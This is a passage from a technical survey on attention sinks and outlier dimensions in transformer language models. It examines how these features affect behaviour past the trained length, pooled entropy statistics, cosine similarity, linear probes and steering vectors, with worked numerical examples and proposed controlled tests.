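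Past the trained length, the first token is still in the cache, but the models have almost stopped attending to it. The failure of full attention therefore doesn't show what happens when attention to the sink token stays strong.

Competition from more tokens can explain only part of the decline. If a head's scores stayed the same and all other tokens competed equally, Llama-3-8B's 46.7% would fall to about 16% in the last interval, not to 0.5%, so the scores must also change. Unfamiliar distances could cause this in Llama and Yi, but the small model has no position encoding, so distance can't directly affect its scores. Its hidden states must have changed in a way that makes its queries match the sink's key less well.

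One possible account is a feedback loop. As the text grows, the initial tokens' share of attention shrinks, which moves later hidden states out of their trained range. Queries computed from those hidden states then match the initial tokens less well, which shrinks their share further. Dong and colleagues did not measure the order of these events, but two of their experiments intervene at different points in the loop.

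In the first, they took the TinyLlama version without position encoding and multiplied attention scores by a factor $\lambda$, either for all tokens or only for attention to the initial tokens. Suppose a sink has a score of $s$ and the other tokens score 0. When the text becomes $k$ times as long, the sink keeps its share if

$$\lambda s = s+\ln k .$$

With $\lambda=1.2$ and a doubled text, this holds for a score of about 3.5. Perplexity within the trained length was 7.53.

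| Text length | $\lambda$ | All scores multiplied | Only scores toward initial tokens multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.2 | 8.95 | 9.82 |
| 8,192 | 1.3 | 17.87 | 32.78 |

Without any correction, the model's perplexity on books at twice the trained length was above 1,000. Strengthening attention to the initial tokens alone achieved most of the full method's improvement at that length. The positional vectors also stretched across more positions, so those at about position 4,900 resembled those originally at position 2,048. At four times the trained length, strengthening attention to the initial tokens alone worked much less well.

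The second experiment edits the hidden states directly. At layer 4 of the same model, the researchers subtracted each token's positional vector and added a stretched version of the vectors from the trained range, leaving the first four tokens unchanged. On books, this lowered perplexity at 4,096 tokens from above 1,000 to 15.58, though it raised perplexity at 2,048 from 11.92 to 13.54. At 8,192 tokens, with a stronger stretch, perplexity was 73.79. This is the best evidence that drifting positional vectors cause the failure. Both repairs were tested in a small model without position encoding, so they may not carry over to Llama-3-8B, where the position encoding must also handle token distances not seen in training.

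### Hidden values that leave their usual range

In *Mesa-Extrapolation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked individual dimensions of the hidden state in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which uses rotary position encoding. The values changed little with position in the first layer but shifted sharply in the second. They used each dimension's value at the trained length of 4,000 tokens as a threshold and predicted that the model would fail once the value passed that threshold in longer texts.

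They used the threshold to compare two ways of changing the position encoding. With Dynamic-NTK, which slows the rotation as the text grows, the values crossed the threshold at about 12,000 tokens. With ReRoPE, which caps all distances at a fixed number, they did not cross it. Both predictions matched how the model performed on long texts. However, the threshold is just the value observed at the trained length, and the plots cover only a few selected dimensions. The agreement shows that these values track failure, but it doesn't show that they cause it.

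The paper also constructs a transformer by hand in which such drift must occur. One head attends evenly to all $t$ tokens. The opening marker's value vector contains a number $M$, and other tokens have 0 in its place. After a constant shift, the head writes

$$o_t=\frac{M}{t}-1+\mathcal{H},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the threshold. The output is above $\mathcal{H}$ as long as $t<M$ and below it afterward. This proves only that transformer weights with this property exist, since $M$ is chosen to equal the trained length.

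The construction is still useful here because it describes a head without a sink. If the head instead gave the marker a fixed share $a$ of its attention, the first term would be $aM$ at every length and the output would not drift. A sink could therefore stabilize this kind of signal if its share stayed constant, but in Dong and colleagues' measurements the share collapsed.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes the same $1/t$ decline for a whole prompt under even attention. It also mentions a proposed remedy, Scalable-Softmax, which multiplies attention scores by $c\ln n$ for a text of $n$ tokens and some constant $c$. A sink with an original score of $s$ then competes with $n$ tokens that score 0 as follows:

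$$\frac{e^{cs\ln n}}{e^{cs\ln n}+n}=\frac{n^{cs}}{n^{cs}+n}.$$

If $cs$ is above 1, the sink's share no longer falls as the text grows.

### Stable models that cannot see the first token

Two of the six TinyLlama versions kept their perplexity and positional vectors stable on texts of 8,192 tokens, four times the trained length. Both used window attention, one with an 80-token window and no position encoding, the other with a 512-token window and rotary encoding. In both, tokens beyond the first window cannot attend to the first token. An attention sink on the first token is therefore not necessary for stable hidden states in a model trained this way.

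The model with an 80-token window works past the trained length because its positional vectors stop changing before that length, which has little to do with sinks. Information moves at most one window per layer, so in TinyLlama's 22 layers it can travel at most $80\times 22=1{,}760$ tokens. Tokens beyond that point receive nothing from the start of the text and share the same positional vector. Since 1,760 is below the trained length of 2,048, training already included tokens with the vector that the model meets beyond 2,048. With a 512-token window the limit is 11,264 tokens, so positional vectors keep changing past the trained length. The 512-token model without position encoding failed, with perplexity on books rising from 12.86 at 2,048 tokens to 713.51 at 4,096.

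That limit doesn't explain why the 512-token model with rotary encoding was stable. The model may get position information from the rotation, which never spans more than 512 tokens, and rely less on signals passed along from the start of the text. Tokens inside the moving window, such as periods, might also act as local sinks, which Dong and colleagues did not check for.

### Gated models on longer texts

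Models with gated attention provide a different comparison, because they can attend to the first token but have almost no sink. Qiu and colleagues started with a standard model and a gated one, each trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, and trained both on another 80 billion tokens in texts of 32,000 tokens. They then applied YaRN, a method that changes the rotation speeds so that longer distances produce more familiar angles. The table shows scores on RULER, the set of long-text tasks used in the eviction tests.

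| Text length | Standard, before YaRN | Gated, before YaRN | Standard, after YaRN | Gated, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 8K | 85.88 | 87.11 | 71.52 | 80.01 |
| 16K | 83.15 | 84.61 | 61.23 | 76.74 |
| 32K | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64K | n/a | n/a | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128K | n/a | n/a | 31.65 | 58.82 |

At 128,000 tokens, the model with almost no sink scored 27 points higher than the model with a sink. If hidden states depended on a strong sink to stay usable on long texts, the model with the sink should have scored higher.

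Most of the standard model's loss came from YaRN's change to its position encoding, though, so the table does not show that sinks make models unstable at great length. At 32,000 tokens, a length within its training, YaRN had already cut the standard model's score from 79.50 to 37.94. Doubling the text to 64,000 tokens then lowered its score by less than half a point, while the gated model lost six points. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model with sinks relies on them to adjust its attention weights, and that the sinks can't adapt when the rotation changes without further training. A gate doesn't depend on the distance to any token, so the change affects it less.

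That explanation agrees with the LM-Infinite results, in which a sink at an unfamiliar distance was useless to LLaMA. Qiu and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and say they can't rigorously explain how sinks affect longer texts. They measured task scores after the extension, not hidden states or sink strength. Gating also improved the model in other ways, so its advantage at 128,000 tokens may not come entirely from the absence of a sink.

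### Measurements in newer models

Recent measurements of sinks mostly stay within the trained length. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) finds that in Qwen3 the sink typically first appears at layer 7, whether the text has 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens. In a larger test of 500 texts, each 256 tokens long, it first appeared there in 499. These lengths are a small fraction of what Qwen3 can process, so the result shows only that the layer where the sink first appears doesn't depend on length between 64 and 1,024 tokens.

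*SinkTrack* (2026) tracked attention to the opening marker in Llama 3.1 8B while the model generated 1,024 tokens after a long input. The marker received between 56% and 61% of attention from position 8,083 to position 9,106, and no other token received more than 6%. The paper calls this sink "immune to attention drift", which is too strong because these positions are well within Llama 3.1's trained length of about 128,000 tokens. The test also used SinkTrack's own method for anchoring context in the marker, so it didn't measure the unmodified model. By contrast, the sink in the older Llama-3-8B had faded to an average of 10% between positions 8,192 and 12,288. The two models have the same size and nearly the same design, which suggests that a sink can persist at these positions if training covers them.

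The pilot by Rizwan and colleagues does test models past their trained length, but the models are tiny. In the ungated model, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% at the trained length of 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768. The researchers argue that the sink got worse, because this share rose from about 30 times what an even split across tokens would give to 97 times. Part of that rise comes from the longer context alone, because with unchanged attention scores the share would have fallen to roughly 8%, or about 60 times an even split at 768 tokens. The sink was therefore somewhat stronger than dilution alone would predict, the opposite of the collapse in Llama-3-8B. The average size of the largest activations barely changed, from 74.9 to 73.4.

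Rizwan and colleagues found no published sink measurements for texts longer than 128,000 tokens. Even below that length, no study cited here compares the hidden states of ordinary tokens with and without a sink while holding distances fixed.

### A crossed test

A comparison using existing open-weight models could independently vary whether the sink is visible and whether the distances between the other tokens are in the trained range. Every condition would use the same text and the same number of visible tokens. For Llama-3-8B, which has a trained length of 8,192 tokens, the cache could hold 1,024.

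| | Distances in range | Distances out of range |
|---|---|---|
| Sink kept | First token and 1,023 recent tokens, numbered consecutively | Same tokens, with the older half of the recent ones moved 10,000 positions further away |
| Sink removed | 1,024 recent tokens, numbered consecutively | Same tokens, with the older half moved 10,000 positions further away |

The first token, when present, would stay within the distances seen in training. A fifth condition could move only that token beyond them, which would repeat the LM-Infinite case that failed.

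A test should compare the hidden states of ordinary tokens at every layer with those of the same tokens when the model reads the last 1,024 tokens on their own. It has to leave out sink tokens, because their massive activations would dominate any average. It should also measure changes in size and direction separately. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) did this for the internal state of a linear-attention model and found that the state's direction drifted steadily away from its direction at the trained length as performance fell. Splitting each hidden state into positional and semantic vectors would also show whether a missing sink disturbs information about a token's position or its content.

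If sinks stabilize hidden states, removing the first token should cause large changes in both columns, and keeping it should limit the damage from unfamiliar distances. If distance is the main cause of drift, the two columns should differ much more than the two rows. The LM-Infinite results suggest that in Llama models, removing the sink and moving tokens out of range each cause drift, and that correcting only one is not enough. In a gated model, removing the first token should make little difference in either column.

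## How one sink token skews statistics pooled over a sequence

Researchers often summarize a layer's hidden states with statistics pooled over every token in a text, such as the mean, the variance or a count of the directions the states occupy. Many of these statistics depend on squared values, so if a sink token's hidden state has 93 times the norm of an ordinary one, it contributes as much as about 8,600 ordinary tokens and can determine the result almost alone.

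### Compression valleys

The best-known case is the *compression valley*, which Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found by measuring how widely a text's hidden states spread out. Let the hidden states of $T$ tokens be the rows of a matrix $X$. Its squared singular values $\sigma_1^2\ge\sigma_2^2\ge\dots$ give the amount of the rows' total squared length that lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The *matrix-based entropy* is

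$$H(X)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}.$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when all the rows lie along one line and $\log r$ when they spread evenly over $r$ directions, so $e^{H}$ is an effective number of directions.

In the Pythia models, this entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and rose again toward the end, and the dip was deeper in larger models. In BERT, which has no causal mask, entropy stayed high throughout. An image model trained to predict the next patch also had a dip. Skean and colleagues attributed the dip to training models to predict the next item, which they thought pushes them to filter out details in their middle layers.

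They also measured entropy within each layer. It fell mostly where the model added a block's output to the residual stream, and much less in the outputs themselves. Massive activations could produce the same pattern, because they persist in the stream.

### Why one large row lowers the entropy

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a single huge hidden state is enough to cause a valley. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's hidden state $x_0$, $R$ the total squared length of all the others, and $\alpha$ the fraction of $R$ that lies along the direction of $x_0$. By definition, $\sigma_1^2$ is the most squared length that any single direction can capture. The direction of $x_0$ captures all of $M$ and a fraction $\alpha$ of $R$, so

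$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R .$$

The top direction's share of the total is therefore at least $p=(M+\alpha R)/(M+R)$, which limits the entropy:

$$H(X)\le -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1),$$

where $r$ is the number of nonzero singular values. As $p$ approaches 1, this limit approaches zero, whatever the other tokens do. Even if no other token points in the sink's direction, $p$ is still $M/(M+R)$, the sink's share of the total squared length.

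They compared entropy, sink ratio and the first token's norm across the layers of Pythia 410M and 6.9B, LLaMA3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B, using about 7,500 math problems from GSM8K. Changes in the norm and the entropy from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9. The correlation between the norm and the sink ratio was weaker, at 0.58. The three changes also appeared together in single-prompt tests of LLaMA3 70B, Qwen2 72B and GPT OSS 120B.

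The entropy valley in Gemma 7B arises differently. The first token has a large norm from the start, and the other tokens' norms shrink before growing again in the late layers. Pooled entropy depends on the ratio of the norms, so it falls in either case.

To test causation, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the feed-forward block adds to the first token at the layers where massive activations arise. In LLaMA3 8B, removing it at the first layer kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of 0.02 and reduced the sink ratio from 0.85–1.0 to zero. Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M build their massive activations in several stages, and removing one stage only partly reversed the compression. They also report exceptions in which sinks survived even though the entropy no longer dropped.

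### Whether the middle layers compress the other tokens

The experiment shows that massive activations cause the drop in pooled entropy, but it does not show what happens to ordinary tokens in the intact model. Removing the massive activation also changes how later layers process every other token, because the attention heads in those layers lose the sink. A more direct test would keep the model unchanged, delete the first row of $X$ and recompute the entropy from the remaining rows. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did not report this calculation.

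The close match between their bound and the measured entropy in the middle layers of Pythia 410M doesn't settle the question either. The bound describes the case in which everything outside the top direction is spread as evenly as possible, but when $p$ is close to 1, that remainder hardly affects the total. If a sink holds 94% of the squared length and the other tokens spread evenly over 100 directions at right angles to it, the effective number of directions is 1.6. If they spread over only 10, it is 1.4.

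The entropy after the ablation is hard to interpret because its scale is unclear. The paper gives the values in bits but labels plots of the same measure as normalized entropy. A value of 0.5 bits would correspond to about 1.4 effective directions, which would mean strong compression even without the massive activation. If the entropy is normalized so that its maximum is 1, a value of 0.5 would correspond to about 14 effective directions in a 200-token text.

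Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues base a wider theory, *Mix-Compress-Refine*, on the valley. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, attention is diffuse and mixes information between tokens. From there to about 85% of the depth, massive activations compress the hidden states and sinks stop most of the mixing. In the last layers, ordinary tokens' norms rise to match the first token's and attention focuses on a few specific positions, which refines the next-token prediction.

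The attention part of this account has support that doesn't depend on pooled entropy. The researchers scored how evenly each token spreads its attention, from 0 to 1, and the average fell from at least 0.7 in the early layers to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the massive activations appeared. The compression part is less secure. The researchers cite text-embedding tasks, such as classification and clustering, where hidden states from 25% to 75% of the depth scored 10% to 20% better than those from early or late layers. This shows that useful information is accessible there, but not that ordinary tokens occupy fewer directions. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the lowest-entropy layers were not the best for embeddings. Texts separated cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise.

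Strong sinks need not make ordinary tokens more alike. Suppose attention adds the same vector $b$ to every token. The mean then also moves by $b$, and each token's difference from the mean stays the same:

$$(x_i+b)-(\bar x+b)=x_i-\bar x .$$

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) uses this fact to show that an attention update can have low rank without making the tokens themselves collapse.

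How people interpret these statistics affects how they design and use models. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) describes the middle layers of a standard model as a collapsed, low-rank space and proposes models with narrower middle layers, which kept a higher entropy. An entropy near zero doesn't show that the extra width was unused, since one sink token can produce that value, though the narrower design may work well for other reasons. In biology, *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) took its features from layer 10 of Evo, a model of DNA sequences, partly because effective rank fell and first-token dominance grew at layer 11. Those two changes alone don't show whether the features at other positions had deteriorated.

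### How the distortion changes with text length

The following figures are illustrative, not measured. They continue the earlier example based on LLaMA2-7B, in which the sink token has a largest value of 2,557 and a norm of 2,968, and every other token has a norm of 32. The example also assumes that, at every sequence length, the other tokens spread evenly over 100 directions at right angles to the sink, so a measure that ignored the sink would always give 100.

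The table includes two other common measures of spread. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) uses the *participation ratio*,

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) uses an *effective rank* that has the same form as $e^H$ but doesn't square the singular values before turning them into shares.

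| Text length in tokens | Sink's share of total squared norm | Sink's contribution to the mean of its largest dimension | Directions by entropy | By participation ratio | By effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 94% | 4.99 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 48 |
| 2,048 | 81% | 1.25 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 72 |
| 8,192 | 51% | 0.31 | 18.9 | 3.8 | 89 |
| 32,768 | 21% | 0.08 | 64.0 | 20.2 | 97 |

As the sequence grows from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, the entropy measure rises sixteenfold, although no ordinary token has changed. The participation ratio is even more sensitive to the sink because it squares the shares again. Effective rank is the least affected of the three but still rises by about a third. Subtracting the mean before computing the covariance doesn't fix this, because it removes only about $1/T$ of the sink's squared length.

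The same effect can hide a real change. If the ordinary tokens collapsed from 100 directions to 10 in the longer text, the entropy measure would still rise from 4.0 to 10.3. The hidden states would appear to have spread out when they had become far more alike.

Including the sink raises the pooled variance too. In the sink's largest dimension, the ordinary tokens have a variance of about 0.25, but the pooled variance is about 3,190 at 2,048 tokens and 200 at 32,768. The sink also makes a text's average depend on its length. The averages of a 512-token text and a 2,048-token text would differ by about 3.7 in that dimension, several times the typical size of an ordinary value, even if their ordinary tokens had identical averages.

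### What changes when researchers separate the sink

In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) compared results with and without the sink's influence. At every layer, they averaged the hidden states within each of 10,000 web passages, then measured how similar the layers were to one another. From these similarities they computed an *effective depth*, which is the number of layers $L$ if the layers are unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. The residual stream keeps the outputs of earlier layers, so even if each layer's output were unrelated to the others, effective depth would be only $2L/(L+1)$, just under 2.

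Fifteen of the 16 models fell below this reference value, while Gemma-3-12B was 17.6% above it. When Gahtan and colleagues scaled every token to the same norm before averaging, Gemma-3-12B also fell below the reference, and across all their controls it was 27% to 42% below. Its first token's norm had peaked at only 11 times the usual size, so a moderate imbalance was enough to reverse the result. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the peak was 310 times the usual size, the gap below the reference grew from 24% to 41% when they used only the second token of each passage.

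The second-token control changes more than the sink, because it replaces the passage with one token that can attend only to itself and the opening marker. Scaling every token is a fairer comparison because it keeps the rest of the passage. Both comparisons concern similarity between layers, so neither shows whether tokens within a layer are compressed.

Other studies report the first token separately. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) plotted norms in GPT-2 Medium for the first position and for all later ones. The first token's norm jumped from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3 in the versions with LayerNorm, but was much closer to the others in the version without it. A single average over all positions would not have shown that the first token accounted for this change. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the lengths of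 ordinary value vectors within a head are similar enough to treat as constant, but only when the sink token is modeled separately.

### Measuring drift in long texts

*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) dropped the first position because that token distorted its plots. This simple step isn't always enough. Oh and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, adding an opening marker moves the massive activations from the first word to the marker, but the first period still has its own. If that period had the same norm as the sink in the example, it would account for 81% of the squared norm left after removing only the first token from the 2,048-token text. Owen and colleagues found much smaller massive activations in Gemma 3 when the opening marker was left out, so two studies of the same model can get different pooled statistics if only one includes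 it.

Identifying sink tokens by their activations is safer than identifying them by position. For image encoders, *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) first finds the layer where the largest update to any token most exceeds the median update. It then identifies one dimension that marks the sink tokens and excludes every token whose value there exceeds 50 in absolute value. The same approach should suit language models, where massive activations stay in fixed dimensions, though the threshold would need to be set for each model. Attention weights need checking as well, because the approach could miss *secondary sinks*, which Wong, Zhang and colleagues describe as fundamentally different from the usual kind in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*.

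The remaining tokens should be compared in equal numbers. Entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens or of dimensions, whichever is smaller, so a longer text can have higher entropy simply because it has more tokens. The tokens' positions also matter, because when a head averages $i$ unrelated value vectors, its output has about $1/i$ the variance of one vector. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) measured a sharp decline in this variance in the first layer of Llama-2-7B with random tokens. Pooling a whole long text therefore mixes early tokens with a growing number of late ones. A better comparison would be between, for example, the 1,000 ordinary tokens before position 2,048 and the 1,000 before position 32,768. It could then separate changes in the tokens' positional vectors from changes in content.

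As a further check, a study can report medians or scale each token's hidden state to norm 1. In the worked example, the median norm is 32 at every sequence length, and scaling reduces the sink's share of the total squared norm at 2,048 tokens from 81% to 0.05%. But scaling also hides any growth or shrinkage in ordinary hidden states, so a study of drift should also report the unscaled norms of those states. Neither step corrects for outlier dimensions, which remain large in the median and after scaling.

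## How outlier dimensions distort similarity measures and linear readouts

Outlier dimensions are large on many or most tokens, so they can distort a comparison of two hidden states, or a score computed from one, even when an analysis excludes every sink token.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two hidden states $u$ and $v$ are, is a sum with one term per dimension:

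$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A dimension that is large on every token adds a large term to the similarity of every pair of tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured these contributions in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and XLNet, all with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia through each model in inputs of 128 tokens and compared 500,000 random pairs. The table covers the layer of each model with the highest average similarity. For the last column, they removed the three dimensions that contributed most, recalculated the similarities, and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the new ones explained.

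| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Share from top dimension | Share from top three | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 23.2% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 4.8% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 30.1% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 15.0% |

In Word2Vec and GloVe, two older systems that give each word one fixed vector, no dimension contributed more than 10.5%.

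The last column matters more than the averages because it shows that deleting three of the 768 dimensions in these layers largely changed which pairs counted as similar. A dimension with the same large value on every token would raise all similarities but mostly preserve their order.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the other dimensions held useful information by comparing the models' similarities with human ratings of word pairs from four datasets. They *standardized* each coordinate $h_i$, replacing it with $(h_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation over many tokens. Standardizing improved agreement with the ratings in all but a few early layers of BERT. Earlier work had concluded that the last layers represent word meaning poorly, but after standardizing, those layers did about as well as the middle ones.

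Subtracting the mean alone helped less than standardizing, and it failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Removing the top seven principal components (the directions of greatest variance) also failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each coordinate with its rank within the vector helped everywhere, though often less than standardizing did.

### Whether GPT-2's extreme values come from the first token

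GPT-2 has massive activations on its first token, but these high cosines come mainly from values that ordinary tokens share. With inputs of 128 tokens, only about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token, too few to produce an average cosine of 0.885. In layers 2 to 11, Timkey and van Schijndel found that pairs of first tokens had an average similarity above 0.99, and pairs of other tokens still averaged 0.623.

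Euclidean distance behaves differently from cosine similarity. In layer 8 of GPT-2, distances computed without the highest-variance dimension still explained 99.0% of the variation in the original distances, but removing the top three dimensions reduced this to 0.7%. Massive activations would produce this pattern because they make the first token far from every other token in several dimensions, so it remains far away when only one is deleted. The few pairs that include the first token can affect the results more with distance than with cosine, because distance has no upper limit and cosine can't exceed 1.

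A newer measurement supports this explanation. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one direction held 96.7% of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2, but only 3.9% when they excluded the first token. Excluding that token would therefore largely correct variance-based measures in this layer, but not the cosine similarities between ordinary tokens.

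### A worked example

Take two unrelated hidden states with 4,096 coordinates. The ordinary coordinates average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one coordinate is 30 in both. A value of 30 is realistic, since *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values of 30 to 40 in the last layers of Llama-3-8B. (That range probably leaves out the first token, which has much larger values.) The ordinary products roughly cancel, so

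$$\cos(u,v)\approx\frac{30^2}{4095\times 0.5^2+30^2}=\frac{900}{1924}\approx 0.47 .$$

Subtracting the coordinate's mean of 30 from both vectors brings the cosine to about 0.

Subtracting the mean works because the large coordinate is constant. Suppose instead that it has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 15. If two unrelated tokens both have a value of 45 there, both still have 15 after subtraction, and their cosine is $225/(1024+225)\approx 0.18$. Standardizing also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so this one contributes 1 to the dot product, as one of 4,096 terms of similar size. That is why subtraction alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

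The mean and standard deviation used for standardizing have to be computed from ordinary tokens. In the earlier example based on LLaMA2-7B, one sink token greatly inflates the standard deviation of its largest dimension. If that token were included, standardizing would shrink an ordinary value of 0.5 to 0.009 in a text of 2,048 tokens and to 0.035 in one of 32,768. The dimension would then contribute almost nothing to any comparison, and its contribution would vary with the length of the text.

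### Regularized probes

In a linear readout, the same percentage change moves the score more when the coordinate is larger, if the weights are equal. If a coordinate of 30 has a weight of 0.1 and drifts by 10%, the score moves by $0.1\times 3=0.3$. The same percentage drift in a coordinate of 0.5 with the same weight moves the score by 0.005. If all 4,095 ordinary coordinates drifted this way and their effects had random signs, together they would move the score by about 0.32, only slightly more than the one large coordinate does.

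How much weight that coordinate gets depends on how researchers choose the weights. A typical probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_n(w\cdot h_n+b)}\right)+\lambda\sum_i w_i^2,$$

where $y_n$ is 1 or −1 depending on the class of example $n$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The intercept $b$ can absorb a constant coordinate. The penalty favors coordinates that vary a lot, however. To make the score vary by an amount $c$, a coordinate with standard deviation $\sigma_i$ needs a weight of $c/\sigma_i$ and adds $\lambda c^2/\sigma_i^2$ to the penalty. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 3 therefore costs 36 times less to use than one with 0.5, even if both separate the classes equally well. Standardizing removes this advantage.

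A sink affects a linear probe's score only if the probe's input includes the sink's hidden state. A probe on the average over a text always includes it, but a probe on the last token usually doesn't, unless that token is itself a delimiter with massive activations. If the averaging probe has a weight of 0.1 on the sink's largest dimension, the sink adds 0.50 to the score of a 512-token text and 0.12 to that of a 2,048-token text, so the score falls with length even though no ordinary token has changed.

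The distortion also depends on whether the probe uses the residual stream or the output of RMSNorm. If the coordinate of 30 rises by 10%, its normalized value rises by only about 5%, and the other normalized values shrink by about 5% because RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the same root mean square. The learned gains can also add outlier dimensions. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found many more outlier dimensions after the first RMSNorm step of LLaMA-13B than before it, and traced the increase to the gains.

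### Difference-of-means directions and projections

Many studies find a concept's direction without training a probe. They collect hidden states from texts that show the concept and texts that don't, and subtract the averages:

$$v=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}.$$

A coordinate that is 30 in both groups cancels. One that varies widely is a problem even if its average differs only slightly between the groups, because the formula ignores variance. Suppose an outlier dimension has group means 1.5 apart and a standard deviation of 15, while 100 ordinary dimensions have means 0.1 apart and standard deviations of 0.5. Along $v$, the groups are 3.25 apart with a standard deviation of 22.5, so they overlap almost completely. A classifier that divides each difference by its variance,

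$$w_i=\frac{\mu_i^{+}-\mu_i^{-}}{\sigma_i^2},$$

separates the same groups by two standard deviations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this situation, in which two groups overlap along the difference-of-means line but a linear classifier separates them fairly well. Outlier dimensions are one possible cause.

The sink matters most when researchers average over all tokens of a prompt. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) defines its prompt activations as such an average, starting from the first position. If one group's prompts have 20 tokens and the other's 25, a sink of length 2,968 adds a vector of length

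$$2968\times\left(\tfrac{1}{20}-\tfrac{1}{25}\right)\approx 29.7$$

to the difference. A real concept difference of 0.1 in every ordinary dimension has a length of only 6.4. About 96% of the direction's squared length would then represent prompt length. If the prompts in each pair have the same length, the sink cancels.

Most studies avoid the problem by using only the final token, according to *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025). Averaging over the last several tokens would also usually exclude the first token.

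To score a new hidden state $h$, researchers project it onto the direction:

$$p(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert},\qquad \mu=\frac{\mu^{+}+\mu^{-}}{2}.$$

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) subtracts this midpoint to set the origin. Without the subtraction, a constant coordinate of 30 adds $30\,v_i/\lVert v\rVert$ to every score. The subtraction fully removes this offset only while the coordinate keeps the value it had in the original examples, so any later drift shifts the score.

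A sink token can get an extreme score along a direction that is unrelated to it. In a unit vector spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each coordinate has a magnitude of 1/64, so the sink's value of 2,557 contributes about 40 to its score. Ordinary tokens' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5. A detector that takes the highest score in a text could therefore return nearly the same number for every text, and one that takes the average would again depend on the text's length.

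### Steering vectors

*Steering* adds a direction to hidden states while the model runs, to make the concept more or less prominent in its output:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Methods differ in where they add the steering vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes one method that adds it at a single position and another that adds it at every position during generation. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* notes that researchers usually add it at all input positions, which would include the attention sink.

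*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* makes the steering strength proportional to each steered token's norm, $\alpha=c\lVert h\rVert$, so a large coordinate increases the strength. In the worked example, the coordinate of 30 raises the norm from 32 to 44, which makes the added vector 37% longer even though the ordinary coordinates are the same.

The effect on a sink is much larger. With $c=0.1$, the vector added to an ordinary token of norm 32 has length 3.2, while the one added to the sink has length 297. If that vector is at right angles to the sink's hidden state, the cosine similarity between the old and new states is 0.995. This small change is still larger than any difference between texts in the earlier example, where two sinks with the same massive activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. Attention heads that rely on a constant key would therefore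 receive a key that never occurred in training. A vector of fixed length 3.2 would barely change the sink.

Scaling to the average norm of a prompt would cause a different error, because the vector's length would depend on the number of tokens in the prompt. In a 20-token prompt with one such sink, the average norm is 179, so $c=0.1$ gives every token a vector of length 18, more than half the norm of an ordinary token. In a 2,048-token prompt, the same setting gives a vector of length 3.3. Scaling to the median norm avoids this error.

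### What outlier dimensions encode

The obvious remedy for all these distortions is to delete the large dimensions, but several studies have found that models use them.

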